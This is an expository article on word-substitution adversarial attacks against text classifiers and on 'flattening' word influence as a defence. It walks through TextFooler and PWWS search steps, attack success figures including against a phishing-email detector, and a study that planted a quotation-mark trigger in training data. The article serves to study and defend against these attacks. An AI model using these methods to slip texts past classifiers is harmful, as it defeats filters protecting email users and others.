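# Flattening word influence as a defence against word-substitution attacks on text models

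## What a word-substitution attack is and what it assumes

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually test classifiers on film reviews, labelled positive or negative, or on news items, labelled by topic. Companies also use them to catch phishing emails. A word-substitution attack is a search for replacement words that keep a text's meaning for people but change the classifier's label.

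The idea came to text from image recognition, where researchers showed in 2013 that very small changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, date the first attack of this kind on text to 2016. That attack chose replacement words at random, so the sentences lost their meaning and often their grammar. Later attacks used near-synonyms, and many began by looking for the words with the most influence. A word's influence is how much removing or altering it changes the model's prediction.

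That habit suggested a defence to Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023). In *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, they asked whether a model would be more robust if its important and unimportant words had about the same influence on the prediction. Flattening means training a model so that the words of an input have similar, small influence. This should leave an attacker with no obvious word to start with, provided that attacks work the way the defence assumes.

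### From words to a label

A neural classifier first looks up an embedding for each word, which is a vector of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents the word. Words that occur in similar contexts usually have embeddings that are close together. The layers of the network then combine these vectors into a single vector for the whole text, called the sentence representation.

The last step turns that representation into probabilities. The model holds one vector of weights for each category. It multiplies the weights with the sentence representation to get a score for the category, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

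P(category k) = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score) over all categories

Suppose a review scores 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative. The probabilities are then 82% and 18%, so the label is "positive". If changing a word shifts the sentence representation enough to bring the scores to 1.1 and 1.3, the probability of "positive" falls to 45% and the label flips. During training, an algorithm adjusts the embeddings, the layers and the weights to minimise the training loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the correct categories on the training texts. A defender can add a regulariser, a term that rewards some property other than fitting the labels, to this loss, as flattening methods often do.

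The classifiers in research on these attacks are mostly small by present standards. The usual targets are convolutional networks, recurrent networks and BERT, a pre-trained language model whose base version has 110 million parameters. Newer papers also test attacks on large language models set up as classifiers. The targets in *PivotAttack* (2026) include Qwen and Gemma.

### What the attacker may change and see

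A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute from its parameters how the output responds to each word. A black-box attacker can only submit texts, each counting as one query, and see the outputs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known black-box attack, which assumes that the attacker receives both the label and the model's confidence in it. Hard-label attacks such as PivotAttack use only the label.

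An attacker can add faint noise to every pixel of an image, but can change a word only by swapping it for another, so the embedding jumps. The replacements come from a thesaurus, from the words with the nearest embeddings, or from a language model that fills in the gap. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that nearness in ordinary embeddings is a poor guide to meaning, since "fast" and "slow" occur in the same contexts and so sit close together. Many attackers, including Jin and colleagues, therefore use embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

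One of the reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A recurrent network correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler replaced three of the review's twelve words, producing "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", and the network labelled the new version positive.

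Huq and Pervin reproduce a longer example from Alzantot and colleagues. The original review describes the acting, the plot and the choice of actors as terrible, and the classifier labels it negative with a probability of 78.0%. The attack changes "terrible" to "horrific" for the acting and the plot and to "horrifying" for the choice of actors. It also changes "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The altered review is, if anything, harsher to a human reader, but the classifier labels it positive with a probability of 59.8%.

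### The limits on a fair attack

If an attacker could write anything, they could always change the model's label by replacing a bad review with a good one. Jin and colleagues therefore require that people still give the altered text its original label, that it mean the same as the original, and that it read as natural, grammatical language. Formally, given a text x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a text x′ that the model does not label y and whose similarity score with x stays above a threshold.

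Published attacks enforce these rules so differently that their results are hard to compare. Some don't limit the number of changes and will alter every word in a sentence if necessary. To address this, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) imposed the same four limits on every attack in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, their benchmark of eleven defences. They measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a whole text into one vector. The angle between two vectors gives a rough score for how similar the texts are in meaning.

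| Limit on the attacker | News items (AG News, 44 words on average) | Film reviews (IMDB, 208 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity score | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Candidate replacements per word | 50 | 50 |
| Share of words changed | 30%, or about 13 words | 10%, or about 21 words |
| Queries per text | 50 × length, or about 2,200 | 50 × length, or about 10,400 |

Other settings restrict the attacker much more. PivotAttack reports results under a budget of 100 queries per text, and *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) studies an attacker who may replace only one word. The query budget matters a great deal for attacks that find influential words by removing each word in turn, because each removal takes one query. On a review of 152 words, the average length in the Yelp restaurant and shop reviews that Jin and colleagues used, such an attack would use up 100 queries before it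 had tested every word once.

The similarity check is the weakest of these limits. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that comparing word embeddings does not easily catch some kinds of invalid substitution. Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 altered film reviews. The judges' labels agreed with those for the originals 92% of the time, and they rated the grammar 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the originals. That is a good result for the attack, but in roughly one case in twelve the classifier may have been responding to a text that people would also label differently. Attack results therefore tend to overstate the model's fault somewhat, by an amount that depends on how strictly the attacker checked the meaning.

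### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attacker has tried to alter each one. Attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled texts whose label the attacker manages to change. Texts that the model gets wrong from the start do not enter into the success rate, because there is nothing to attack. So the three numbers are tied together:

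attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

If a model labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attacker then flips the model's label on 630 of those 900 texts, 270 remain correct. Accuracy under attack is 27%, and the attack success rate is 630/900, or 70%.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tests a classifier on 498 emails against TextBugger, an attack that misspells words as well as replacing them. The classifier labelled 443 emails correctly (88.96%) before the attack, and TextBugger skipped the other 55. The attack succeeded on 415 of the 443, a success rate of 93.68%, and left the classifier correct on only 28 of the 498 (5.62%). It altered 57% of the words on average, and the success rate is hard to interpret without that figure.

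The relation is exact only if all the figures come from the same texts, and often they do not. Zhan and colleagues, for example, measured accuracy under attack on 600 randomly chosen test texts. Small mismatches are normal. For an undefended BERT model under TextFooler, Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.5%, an accuracy under attack of 19.1% and a success rate of 79.6%, while the formula gives 79.8%.

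Attack success rate is more seriously misleading when a defence lowers clean accuracy. Compare the invented model above with a second one that scores 80% on clean texts and the same 27% under attack. The second model's attack success rate is 66%, lower than the first model's 70%, but it labels no more of the attacked texts correctly and gets more of the clean ones wrong. Anyone judging a defence needs both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

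Undefended models did very badly on these measures when the attacks were new. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, with 16.7% of the words changed and 166 queries per text. On the longer IMDB reviews, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) tests three attacks on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, and finds that all three still cut accuracy substantially. The most damaging, GAversary, changes just under twice as many words as the other two and sends more queries. Results vary more when the attacker can send only a few queries. With a budget of 100 queries, PivotAttack's success rate against one of its target classifiers was 51.5% on MR but only 12.9% on the Yelp reviews.

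### The usual remedy

Most people who want a more robust classifier start with adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the model. In the simplest version, the defender attacks the model on its own training texts, adds the successful altered texts to the training set with their original labels, and trains again. This raised BERT's accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7% in tests by Jin and colleagues. Li and colleagues used the same idea on news items and reached 38.6%, against 19.1% for the undefended model, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts (94.4% against 94.5%). Other versions add small, deliberately harmful shifts to the embeddings during training instead of using altered texts.

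The simple version can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible altered texts, because their number grows exponentially with length. Ten words with five acceptable replacements each already allow about 60 million versions of one sentence, and the defender can train on only a handful, which also take time to produce. Zhan and colleagues add that a model trained on altered texts becomes robust only to the kinds of alteration used in training. Flattening is appealing largely because it needs no altered texts from any attacker and relies instead on a theory of why attacks succeed.

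### The assumption in three claims

That theory contains three claims: that a few words in a text have most of the influence, that attacks succeed because they change those words, and that a model with evenly spread influence would therefore be harder to attack. Any of these claims can be false on its own, though they are easy to confuse because each sounds like a restatement of the one before.

Jin and colleagues observe that only some keywords strongly influence the model, and Zhan and colleagues treat a similar observation as the common premise of earlier search methods. This is plausible for a one-line review with a single damning adjective. But a long review that faults the acting, the script, the casting and the ending gives a classifier many separate grounds for "negative", and perhaps no single word matters much. The attack figures loosely fit this picture. TextFooler needed to change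 about three words in an average MR sentence to fool BERT, and about thirteen in an average IMDB review. Where influence is already spread out, flattening changes little, and the model may still be open to attack.

Attacks could also succeed for reasons other than the influence of the words they remove. Roth and colleagues list several search methods that never rank words by influence. Some go through the text in order, some pick words at random, and others evolve a population of candidate texts. The attack on the "terrible" review above was of the evolving kind, which selects the word to replace at random, but it still changed "terrible" in all three places. An attacker without a ranking may therefore still find the influential words, so the existence of these methods doesn't settle whether attacks depend on influence. An attack may also succeed because of the word it inserts. *Single Word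 Change is All You Need* defines a score for how capable a particular word is of flipping a classifier's predictions across many texts.

Finally, even if a few words carry most of the influence and attacks work by changing them, spreading influence evenly might not make the model safer. Flattening methods commonly measure a word's influence by removing it or by calculating the model's sensitivity to it, whereas the attacker replaces it with another word. Suppose deleting "terrible" lowers a classifier's probability of "negative" by two points, but replacing it with "horrific" lowers it by thirty, because the training data contained "horrific" mainly in praise of horror films. Every word in the review could have little influence when deleted, and the swap would still work. An attacker may also change several words. Under the limits that Li and colleagues set, a 44-word news item allows thirteen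 changes. If the model started at 90% confidence, each change lowered that by four points, and the effects simply added up, its confidence would fall to 38%.

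## Measuring how much each word influences a prediction

Testing any of the three claims requires measuring how much each word in a text influences the prediction. Researchers mostly do this by deleting the word and seeing how the prediction changes, or by calculating the model's sensitivity to the word. Deletion is slow but easy to interpret. The sensitivity calculation is fast enough to use during training, but it can rank the words differently.

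### Deleting one word at a time

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's influence as the fall in probability when the word is missing:

influence of word i = P(label | text) − P(label | text without word i)

The value is positive if the word supported the label and negative if it counted against the label. Feng and colleagues use the label that the model originally predicted, while Zhan and colleagues use the correct label. The two labels are the same for any text that the model classifies correctly.

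Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | P(positive) without it | Influence | Share of total absolute influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.40 | 0.50 | 74% |
| but | 0.82 | 0.08 | 12% |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.05 | 7% |
| acting | 0.86 | 0.04 | 6% |
| plot | 0.89 | 0.01 | 1% |
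| the, is, the, is (each) | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |

The absolute values of the influences add up to 0.68, so "wonderful" has 0.50/0.68, or 74%, of the total. Deleting it flips the label to "negative", and an attacker who ranks words this way would try to replace it first. "Thin" has negative influence because deleting it removes a criticism.

Researchers delete words in different ways. Some cut the word out, which moves every later word one place forward. Others replace it with a placeholder. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) uses both methods, ranking words by cutting them out in one attack and by replacing them with the marker for an unknown word in another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the marker that hides words during BERT's pre-training. GPT-2 has no such marker, so the paper uses the end-of-text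 marker for that model. Influence scores from different placeholders are not strictly comparable.

Deletion takes one query for the full text and one for each word, or 133 queries for a film review of 132 words, the median length in the IMDB sample that Edin and colleagues used. It works on any black-box model that returns probabilities.

### The gradient norm

A researcher who has the model itself can avoid all those queries. The gradient of a score with respect to a word's embedding is a list of numbers, one for each number in the embedding. Each says how fast the score would change if that part of the embedding changed slightly. Zhan and colleagues take the length of this list, treated as a vector, as the word's influence:

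influence of word i = ‖ ∂(score of the correct label) / ∂(embedding of word i) ‖

If an embedding had only two numbers and the derivatives were 0.3 and −0.4, the gradient's length would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every word, however long the text is. To rank the words of 10,000 reviews of 132 words each, deletion takes 1.33 million forward passes, while the gradient norm takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. This is a strong reason to use gradients in a training method that has to rank words repeatedly.

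One reason the two measures can disagree is that the gradient norm is never negative, so it does not distinguish a word that supports the label from one that counts against it. For example, "thin" might score as high as "wonderful".

The norm also uses only one label's score, whereas the probability depends on the difference between scores. Suppose that in the earlier example, where a review scores 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative, one word adds 0.4 to both scores. The word's gradient norm may be large because the positive score is sensitive to it, but deleting the word would lower the scores to 1.6 and 0.1 and leave the probability at 82%.

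The gradient also describes very small shifts in the embedding, whereas deletion is a large change. A classifier might respond to any strong praise in the same way, so that nudging the embedding of "wonderful" has no effect but removing the word changes the prediction. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient at 50 points on a straight line from an all-zero embedding to the real one. This takes about 50 times as much computation.

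Feng and colleagues use a variant that takes less computation. They multiply the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and add up the products. The sum estimates the size and sign of the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. In their experiments, this method picked the same words for removal as deleting every word in turn. This is good evidence for their variant on their models, but not for the gradient norm, which discards the sign. Deletion is better for judging a finished model because it measures an actual change in the model's output.

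### Measures of concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few words carry most of the total influence in a text. The simplest measure is the top-k share, the absolute influence of the k most influential words divided by the total. In the invented review, the top-1 share is 74%, the top-2 share is 85% and the top-3 share is 93%.

Entropy takes all the words into account. Write pᵢ for word i's share of the total influence:

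entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The entropy is zero if one word has all the influence and ln n if all n words have equal shares. For the review it is 0.90, against a maximum of ln 9 = 2.20, so the normalised entropy is 0.41. Raising *e* to the power of 0.90 gives 2.5, so influence is about as concentrated as if two or three words shared it equally. Researchers already apply both measures to quantities inside language models other than influence on a prediction. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) applies entropy to attention scores, the weights with which a model draws on earlier words, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) combines a top-30 share with normalised entropy for a model's internal features.

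Shares and entropy don't measure the size of the influence. If every value in the review were ten times smaller, deleting "wonderful" would lower the probability by only 0.05, but the top-1 share would still be 74%. A defender who wants influence to be small therefore also needs a measure of its size.

The area over the perturbation curve does this. Zhan and colleagues delete the most influential word, then the two most influential, and so on up to K words, where K is 40% of the text's length. They average the falls in probability:

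area = 1/(K + 1) × the sum, for k = 1 to K, of [P(correct label | text) − P(correct label | text without its k most influential words)]

Dividing by K + 1 counts the unaltered text as a step with no fall. They then repeat the calculation starting from the least influential words and subtract the second area from the first. The difference is their main measure of whether words have similar influence.

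Forty per cent of the review's nine words is 3.6, which rounds down to K = 3. If the effects of deletions add up, the total drop in probability is 0.50 after removing "wonderful", 0.58 after also removing "but", and 0.53 after also removing "thin". The area is (0.50 + 0.58 + 0.53)/4, or 0.40. Removing the three least influential words doesn't change the probability, so their area is zero and the gap is 0.40.

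### How concentrated influence is in trained models

Zhan and colleagues measured these areas for nine models they had trained in the ordinary way, ranking words by gradient norm. Each cell below gives the average fall in probability when the most influential words are removed first, then the average fall when the least influential are removed first.

| Model | MR (one-sentence film reviews) | SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | IMDB (full film reviews) |
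|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.096 / 0.046 | 0.083 / 0.022 | 0.070 / 0.006 |
| Convolutional network | 0.094 / 0.024 | 0.094 / 0.028 | 0.124 / 0.041 |
| BERT | 0.064 / 0.018 | 0.042 / 0.013 | 0.059 / 0.023 |

Influence is uneven in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The most influential words matter two to four times as much as the least influential in eight of them, and nearly twelve times as much in the recurrent network on IMDB. Influence isn't clearly more even in longer texts, although a long review can give many reasons for its verdict. For two of the three models, the gap between the most and least influential words is wider on IMDB, which has longer reviews, than on MR. To explain their own results, Edin and colleagues hypothesise that models usually rely on a small subset of the words in a long text.

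The drops are also small. Deleting up to 40% of an MR sentence, starting with the words that should matter most, lowers BERT's probability for the correct label by 6.4 points on average, whereas a single word accounted for 50 points in the invented review. The small drop could mean that individual words already have fairly little influence on BERT's predictions, that the gradient norm often misses the words that matter, or that BERT stays confident on texts with many words missing. The average alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

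Du and colleagues studied which words have the most influence in MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and in FEVER, where it checks a claim against evidence. For each label, they ranked the words in the training set by how strongly they were associated with that label. The distribution was long-tailed, with a few strongly associated words and many weakly associated ones. They defined the head of the distribution as the top 5% of words, which were mostly function words, negations, punctuation and numbers.

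They then used integrated gradients to find the most influential words in each training text for a BERT-based classifier. On MNLI, the most influential word came from the head of the long-tailed word distribution in 25.3% of texts, at least one of the top two did in 51.3%, and at least one of the top three did in 66.0%. The figures for FEVER were 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%. The long tail describes how words are associated with labels across the whole training set, and it does not show that influence is concentrated within a text. The percentages are also hard to compare with chance, because head words such as "not" and "is" make up far more than 5% of ordinary text.

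Another of their results bears more directly on concentration. On MNLI, the most influential word was in the second sentence for 75.8% to 96.3% of texts, depending on the label, even though the task is to compare the two sentences. They also trained a model to rely on a single feature by adding a rare quotation mark to the second sentence in 10% of the training pairs labelled "entailment". When they put the same mark into every test pair, the model predicted "entailment" for all of them, so it got every contradiction and neutral pair wrong. A concentration score for one text does not reveal this kind of trigger, so a defender has to look for words with high influence across many texts.

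Measurements on larger models come mostly from text generation. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted words from the context of Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 models as they reasoned step by step, and compared the models' probabilities for the next word with and without each one. In their plots for Qwen-3.5-4B, the differences spike at isolated words, some of them far from the predicted word, rather than shrinking smoothly with distance.

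Jiang and colleagues also scored every word in the prompt by how much deleting it changed the probability of the model's whole response. They then suppressed the highest-scoring word by setting its stored vectors to zero, which kept the other words in place, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 72.3% to 44.2% for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 86.5% to 67.9% for Gemma-3-12B. When they suppressed a randomly chosen candidate word instead, accuracy was 73.5% and 84.2%, respectively.

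One word can therefore matter a great deal to a recent model, but this is weak support for flattening. Jiang and colleagues think the most influential word was often a number needed for the sum, and a model that ignored such a word would be worse. When they asked the model which words it could do without and suppressed the most influential of those, accuracy on GSM8K rose instead, to 81.2% for Qwen-3.5-4B and 87.8% for Gemma-3-12B. The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. The instructions steered the model towards calling function words unnecessary, but the gain in accuracy suggests that some of the influence was harmful. Ranking words by influence does not separate the harmful words from the ones the model needs.

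A word's influence can change with the model and the task. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) finds that "step-by-step" and "think" both have high influence in instructions to language models, but neither is always the more influential. Even words with little meaning can matter. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing "the" from prompts made almost no difference to question answering, but removing "a" made the answers worse.

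### Texts unlike anything in training

Deleting words produces texts that no one would write, and a classifier trained on whole sentences may respond to them unpredictably. A fall in probability may come from the broken grammar rather than the loss of the word. Manna and Sett, summarising the criticisms, note that many researchers have found that deletion takes inputs outside the range of the training data. The area over the perturbation curve is especially prone to this problem because calculating it involves deleting up to 40% of the text.

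Feng and colleagues used a procedure they call input reduction to show how badly measuring word influence can go wrong. They repeatedly deleted the least influential word, remeasuring influence after each deletion, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. To find the shortest possible texts, they kept several partly shortened versions at each step. They tried this on answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence entails another (SNLI) and answering questions about a picture (VQA), shortening only the question or, for SNLI, the second sentence.

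Removing the words with the lowest influence scores left mostly nonsense, although people expect the remaining words to be the ones that justify the answer. On average, 2.3 words remained for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues found that crowd workers, unlike the model, usually could not answer correctly from the reduced text. On 200 examples per task, human accuracy fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1% to 40.6% on VQA. On the SNLI pairs whose correct answer was "entailment", it fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. When the workers had to choose between the reduced text and a text cut to the same length at random, they chose each about equally often.

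In one example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the paragraph described both teams' arrangements. "Broncos" had the lowest influence of any word, so it was removed first. After that, a person could not have known which team the question was about, but the model kept answering correctly with a confidence of about 0.9. The influence score was accurate, because the model did ignore the key word. A low score therefore doesn't show that a word is unimportant to the meaning, and a model can have flat influence because it ignores words it should use.

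Influence scores also change when words are removed. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing just one other word, which had hardly any influence itself, changed "advertisement" from the most influential word to the least influential. A ranking made once from the full text can therefore be out of date after the first change.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to lower its confidence on meaningless input. To test this, they trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed, and the average length of the reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". The remedy was only partial, since reduced texts still averaged just 2.2 words on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA.

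### Words that combine and words that duplicate each other

Deleting one word at a time measures what each word contributes while all the others are present. This captures a word's full influence only if the effects of words add up. Edin and colleagues use four small invented models to show what happens when they don't. Each model takes four words and outputs 1.0 when all are present. The table below gives the highest and lowest possible areas for each model, averaged over the removal of all four words. The last column follows from the formulas.

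| Model's output | Highest area | Lowest area | Gap | Largest fall from deleting one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for words 1 to 4, added up | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for words 1 to 4, added up | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 if word 1 **or** 2 is present, plus 0.3 if word 3 **or** 4 is | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 0.7 if words 1 **and** 2 are present, plus 0.3 if words 3 **and** 4 are | 0.925 | 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.7 |

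In the two additive models, the gap is wider where one word dominates, as intended. The "or" model is the dangerous case for a defender. Words 1 and 2 duplicate each other, as "superb" and "wonderful" might in a review, so deleting either changes nothing. Every word has zero influence and the model looks perfectly flat, but an attacker who changes both words removes 0.7 of the output. In the "and" model, deleting words one at a time overstates their influence. The four influences are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 2.0 for an output of only 1.0. The gap is 0.275 for both models, even though changing one word has no effect on the "or" model and can remove 0.7 of the output of the "and" model.

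Edin and colleagues found large differences between real models too. On 339 very short Yelp reviews, the highest possible area averaged about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and about 0.3 for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on IMDB. An area of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for RoBERTa but low for BERT. They found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared such areas across models without accounting for these differences. They propose rescaling each area by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text, which often changed how the models ranked.

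Flattening is hard to measure because the models before and after training are different. A smaller gap may mean that influence has evened out, that the gradient no longer picks out the most influential words, or that the new model stays confident whichever words are missing. Rescaling alone does not solve this, because it is meant to judge how well the words are ranked and deliberately removes the effect of how many words a model relies on, which the defender wants to measure. The distance between the highest and lowest possible areas is more useful here because it does not depend on the gradient ranking the words correctly.

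Finding those limits exactly means trying every order in which the words could be removed, which is feasible only for the shortest texts. Edin and colleagues approximate them by keeping only the best few orders at each step. With five orders, a 100-word text took about a minute on one graphics processor and a 512-token text about ten minutes. Models trained on news items from AG News needed 1,000 orders before the limits settled, although the texts were short. The researchers suspect that some words in these items influence the prediction only when removed together, but they have not confirmed this.

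Deleting words in pairs is a way to check for words that carry duplicate information with less computation. A 44-word news item has 946 pairs, so this needs about 21 times as many queries as deleting single words, and it still misses effects that appear only when three words are deleted together.

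## Testing whether attacks depend on the influential words

The best-known attacks replace the most influential words first. To test whether they need that order, researchers have also run the same attacks with the words in random order and counted how many fewer succeeded.

### How TextFooler and PWWS search

TextFooler's search is greedy, meaning that it settles one word at a time and never undoes a choice. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the general procedure, and Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, list TextFooler's filters. The attack goes as follows:

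1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and orders the words by how far the probability of the correct label falls. Researchers call this step the importance ranking.
2. Starting with the most influential word, the attacker lists the 50 words with the nearest embeddings as candidate replacements.
3. The attacker drops any candidate that has a similarity to the original word below 0.7 (on a scale where 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way), that is a different part of speech, or that takes the similarity score of the whole text below a threshold.
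4. The attacker submits the text once with each remaining candidate and keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most.
5. If the label has changed, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the change and moves to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if the words run out.

TextFooler also does not replace very common words such as "the" and "is". The model classifies the invented review from earlier, "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful", as positive with a probability of 0.90. "Wonderful" has the most influence, so the attacker replaces it first. Suppose four candidates pass the filters and "wondrous" lowers the probability the most, to 0.62. The label is still positive, so the attacker keeps "wondrous" and turns to "acting". Changing it to "performance" lowers the probability to 0.53, and changing "plot" to "storyline"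 lowers it to 0.46. The label is now negative, so the attack stops.

PWWS, an attack from 2019 whose name stands for "probability weighted word saliency", also goes through the words in a fixed order, but it weights the ranking by what the attacker could put in each word's place. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, the attacker replaces each word with the marker for an unknown word, notes the change in probability, and multiplies it by the largest fall that any permitted replacement for that word would cause:

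PWWS score of word i = influence of word i × largest fall from replacing word i

Suppose "wonderful" has an influence of 0.50, but its best replacement lowers the probability by only 0.02. Its score is 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010. If "acting" has an influence of 0.04 and a replacement that lowers the probability by 0.30, its score is 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012. PWWS would therefore start with "acting", while TextFooler would start with "wonderful".

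### Counting the queries

Attackers rank words to save queries. With T candidates for each of W words, an attacker can write (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text, because each word can stay the same or take any of its T replacements. The table gives this number for a 20-word text with 50 candidates per word, assuming all candidates pass the filters.

| Search | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
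| TextFooler, changing three words | 1 + 20 + 3 × 50 | 171 |
| TextFooler, changing all 20 words | 1 + 20 + 20 × 50 | 1,021 |
| PWWS, before changing any word | 1 + 20 + 20 × 50 | 1,021 |
| Greedy search without a ranking, changing three words | 1 + 50 × (20 + 19 + 18) | 2,851 |
| Greedy search without a ranking, changing all 20 words | 1 + 50 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) | 10,501 |
| Every combination | 51^20 − 1 | about 1.4 × 10^34 |

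The greedy search without a ranking tries every candidate for every remaining word before each change, so it always makes the most damaging single change available. The number of queries it needs grows with the square of the text's length, whereas TextFooler's grows in proportion to the length. Trying every combination of substitutions would take about 4.5 × 10^17 years on a computer that answered a billion queries a second.

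Because of the filters, real attacks need far fewer queries than this. On one-sentence film reviews (MR), under strict similarity rules, Yoo and colleagues measured an average of 29 queries per successful attack with TextFooler's ranking and 35 for the greedy search without a ranking. On the longer Yelp reviews, with a looser source of synonyms, the averages were 364 with the ranking and 3,668 without it.

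### Why a large gradient should attract changes

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, offer a mathematical reason for attacks to concentrate on influential words. They start with an idealised attacker who can shift embeddings freely and wants the model to output a particular wrong label. The attacker has a loss that falls as the model moves towards that label, and shifts each word's embedding a little way down its slope:

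new embedding of word i = old embedding − step size × ∂loss / ∂(embedding of word i)

Let P be the model's probability for the original label. Shen and colleagues treat the loss as a function of P, so the chain rule splits the derivative into two factors:

∂loss / ∂(embedding of word i) = ∂loss / ∂P × ∂P / ∂(embedding of word i)

The first factor is the same for every word, so differences between words come entirely from the second, the gradient of the prediction with respect to that word. If one word's gradient has a length of 0.5 and another's 0.1, the attack moves the first word five times as far. Shen and colleagues conclude that attacks disturb words with larger gradients more.

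The argument fits an attack on images better than an attack on words, where the vocabulary determines how far an embedding jumps and in which direction. Roth and colleagues give a first-order estimate of how such a jump changes the score, found by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings, number by number, and adding up the products. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has a length of 0.5. A replacement that shifts the embedding by (0.6, −0.8) changes the score by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. A replacement that shifts it just as far, by (0.8, 0.6), changes the score by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. A large gradient therefore means that a damaging replacement could exist, but whether one does depends on the words near the original.

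The estimate also assumes that the loss is roughly linear around the text and that the other words stay fixed. Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption holds in most cases, although attacks that rely on the estimate usually succeed anyway. Shen and colleagues' derivation is good evidence that a word with a tiny gradient makes a poor target for a small change, but it is much weaker evidence about the large changes that real attackers make.

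### Attacks that change a single word

If a few words decide a prediction, changing one of them should often change the prediction. *Single Word Change is All You Need* measures how often this happens. The researchers attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, BAE and CLARE. BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the context.

| Attack | News (AG News): success rate | News: successes that changed one word | Film reviews (MR): success rate | Film reviews: successes that changed one word |
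|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of all correctly labelled texts that each attack flipped with one change. The share is about 36% of film reviews and 11% of news items for TextFooler, and about 60% and 33% for CLARE. At least for this classifier, the labels of many short reviews therefore depend on one word, while most news items that TextFooler flipped needed two or more changes.

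Many of the altered texts also contained the same new word in different places. For example, the classifier repeatedly labelled business news as technology news when "online" was inserted. An attacker who knows such a word hardly needs to know which words in the text matter.

The researchers therefore measured the single-word flip capability of each word in the classifier's vocabulary, which is the share of correctly labelled texts whose label changes when that word replaces one of the text's words, at whichever position works. If a classifier labels 200 reviews correctly, and replacing one word with "horrific" can change the label of 30 of them, the flip capability of "horrific" is 15%.

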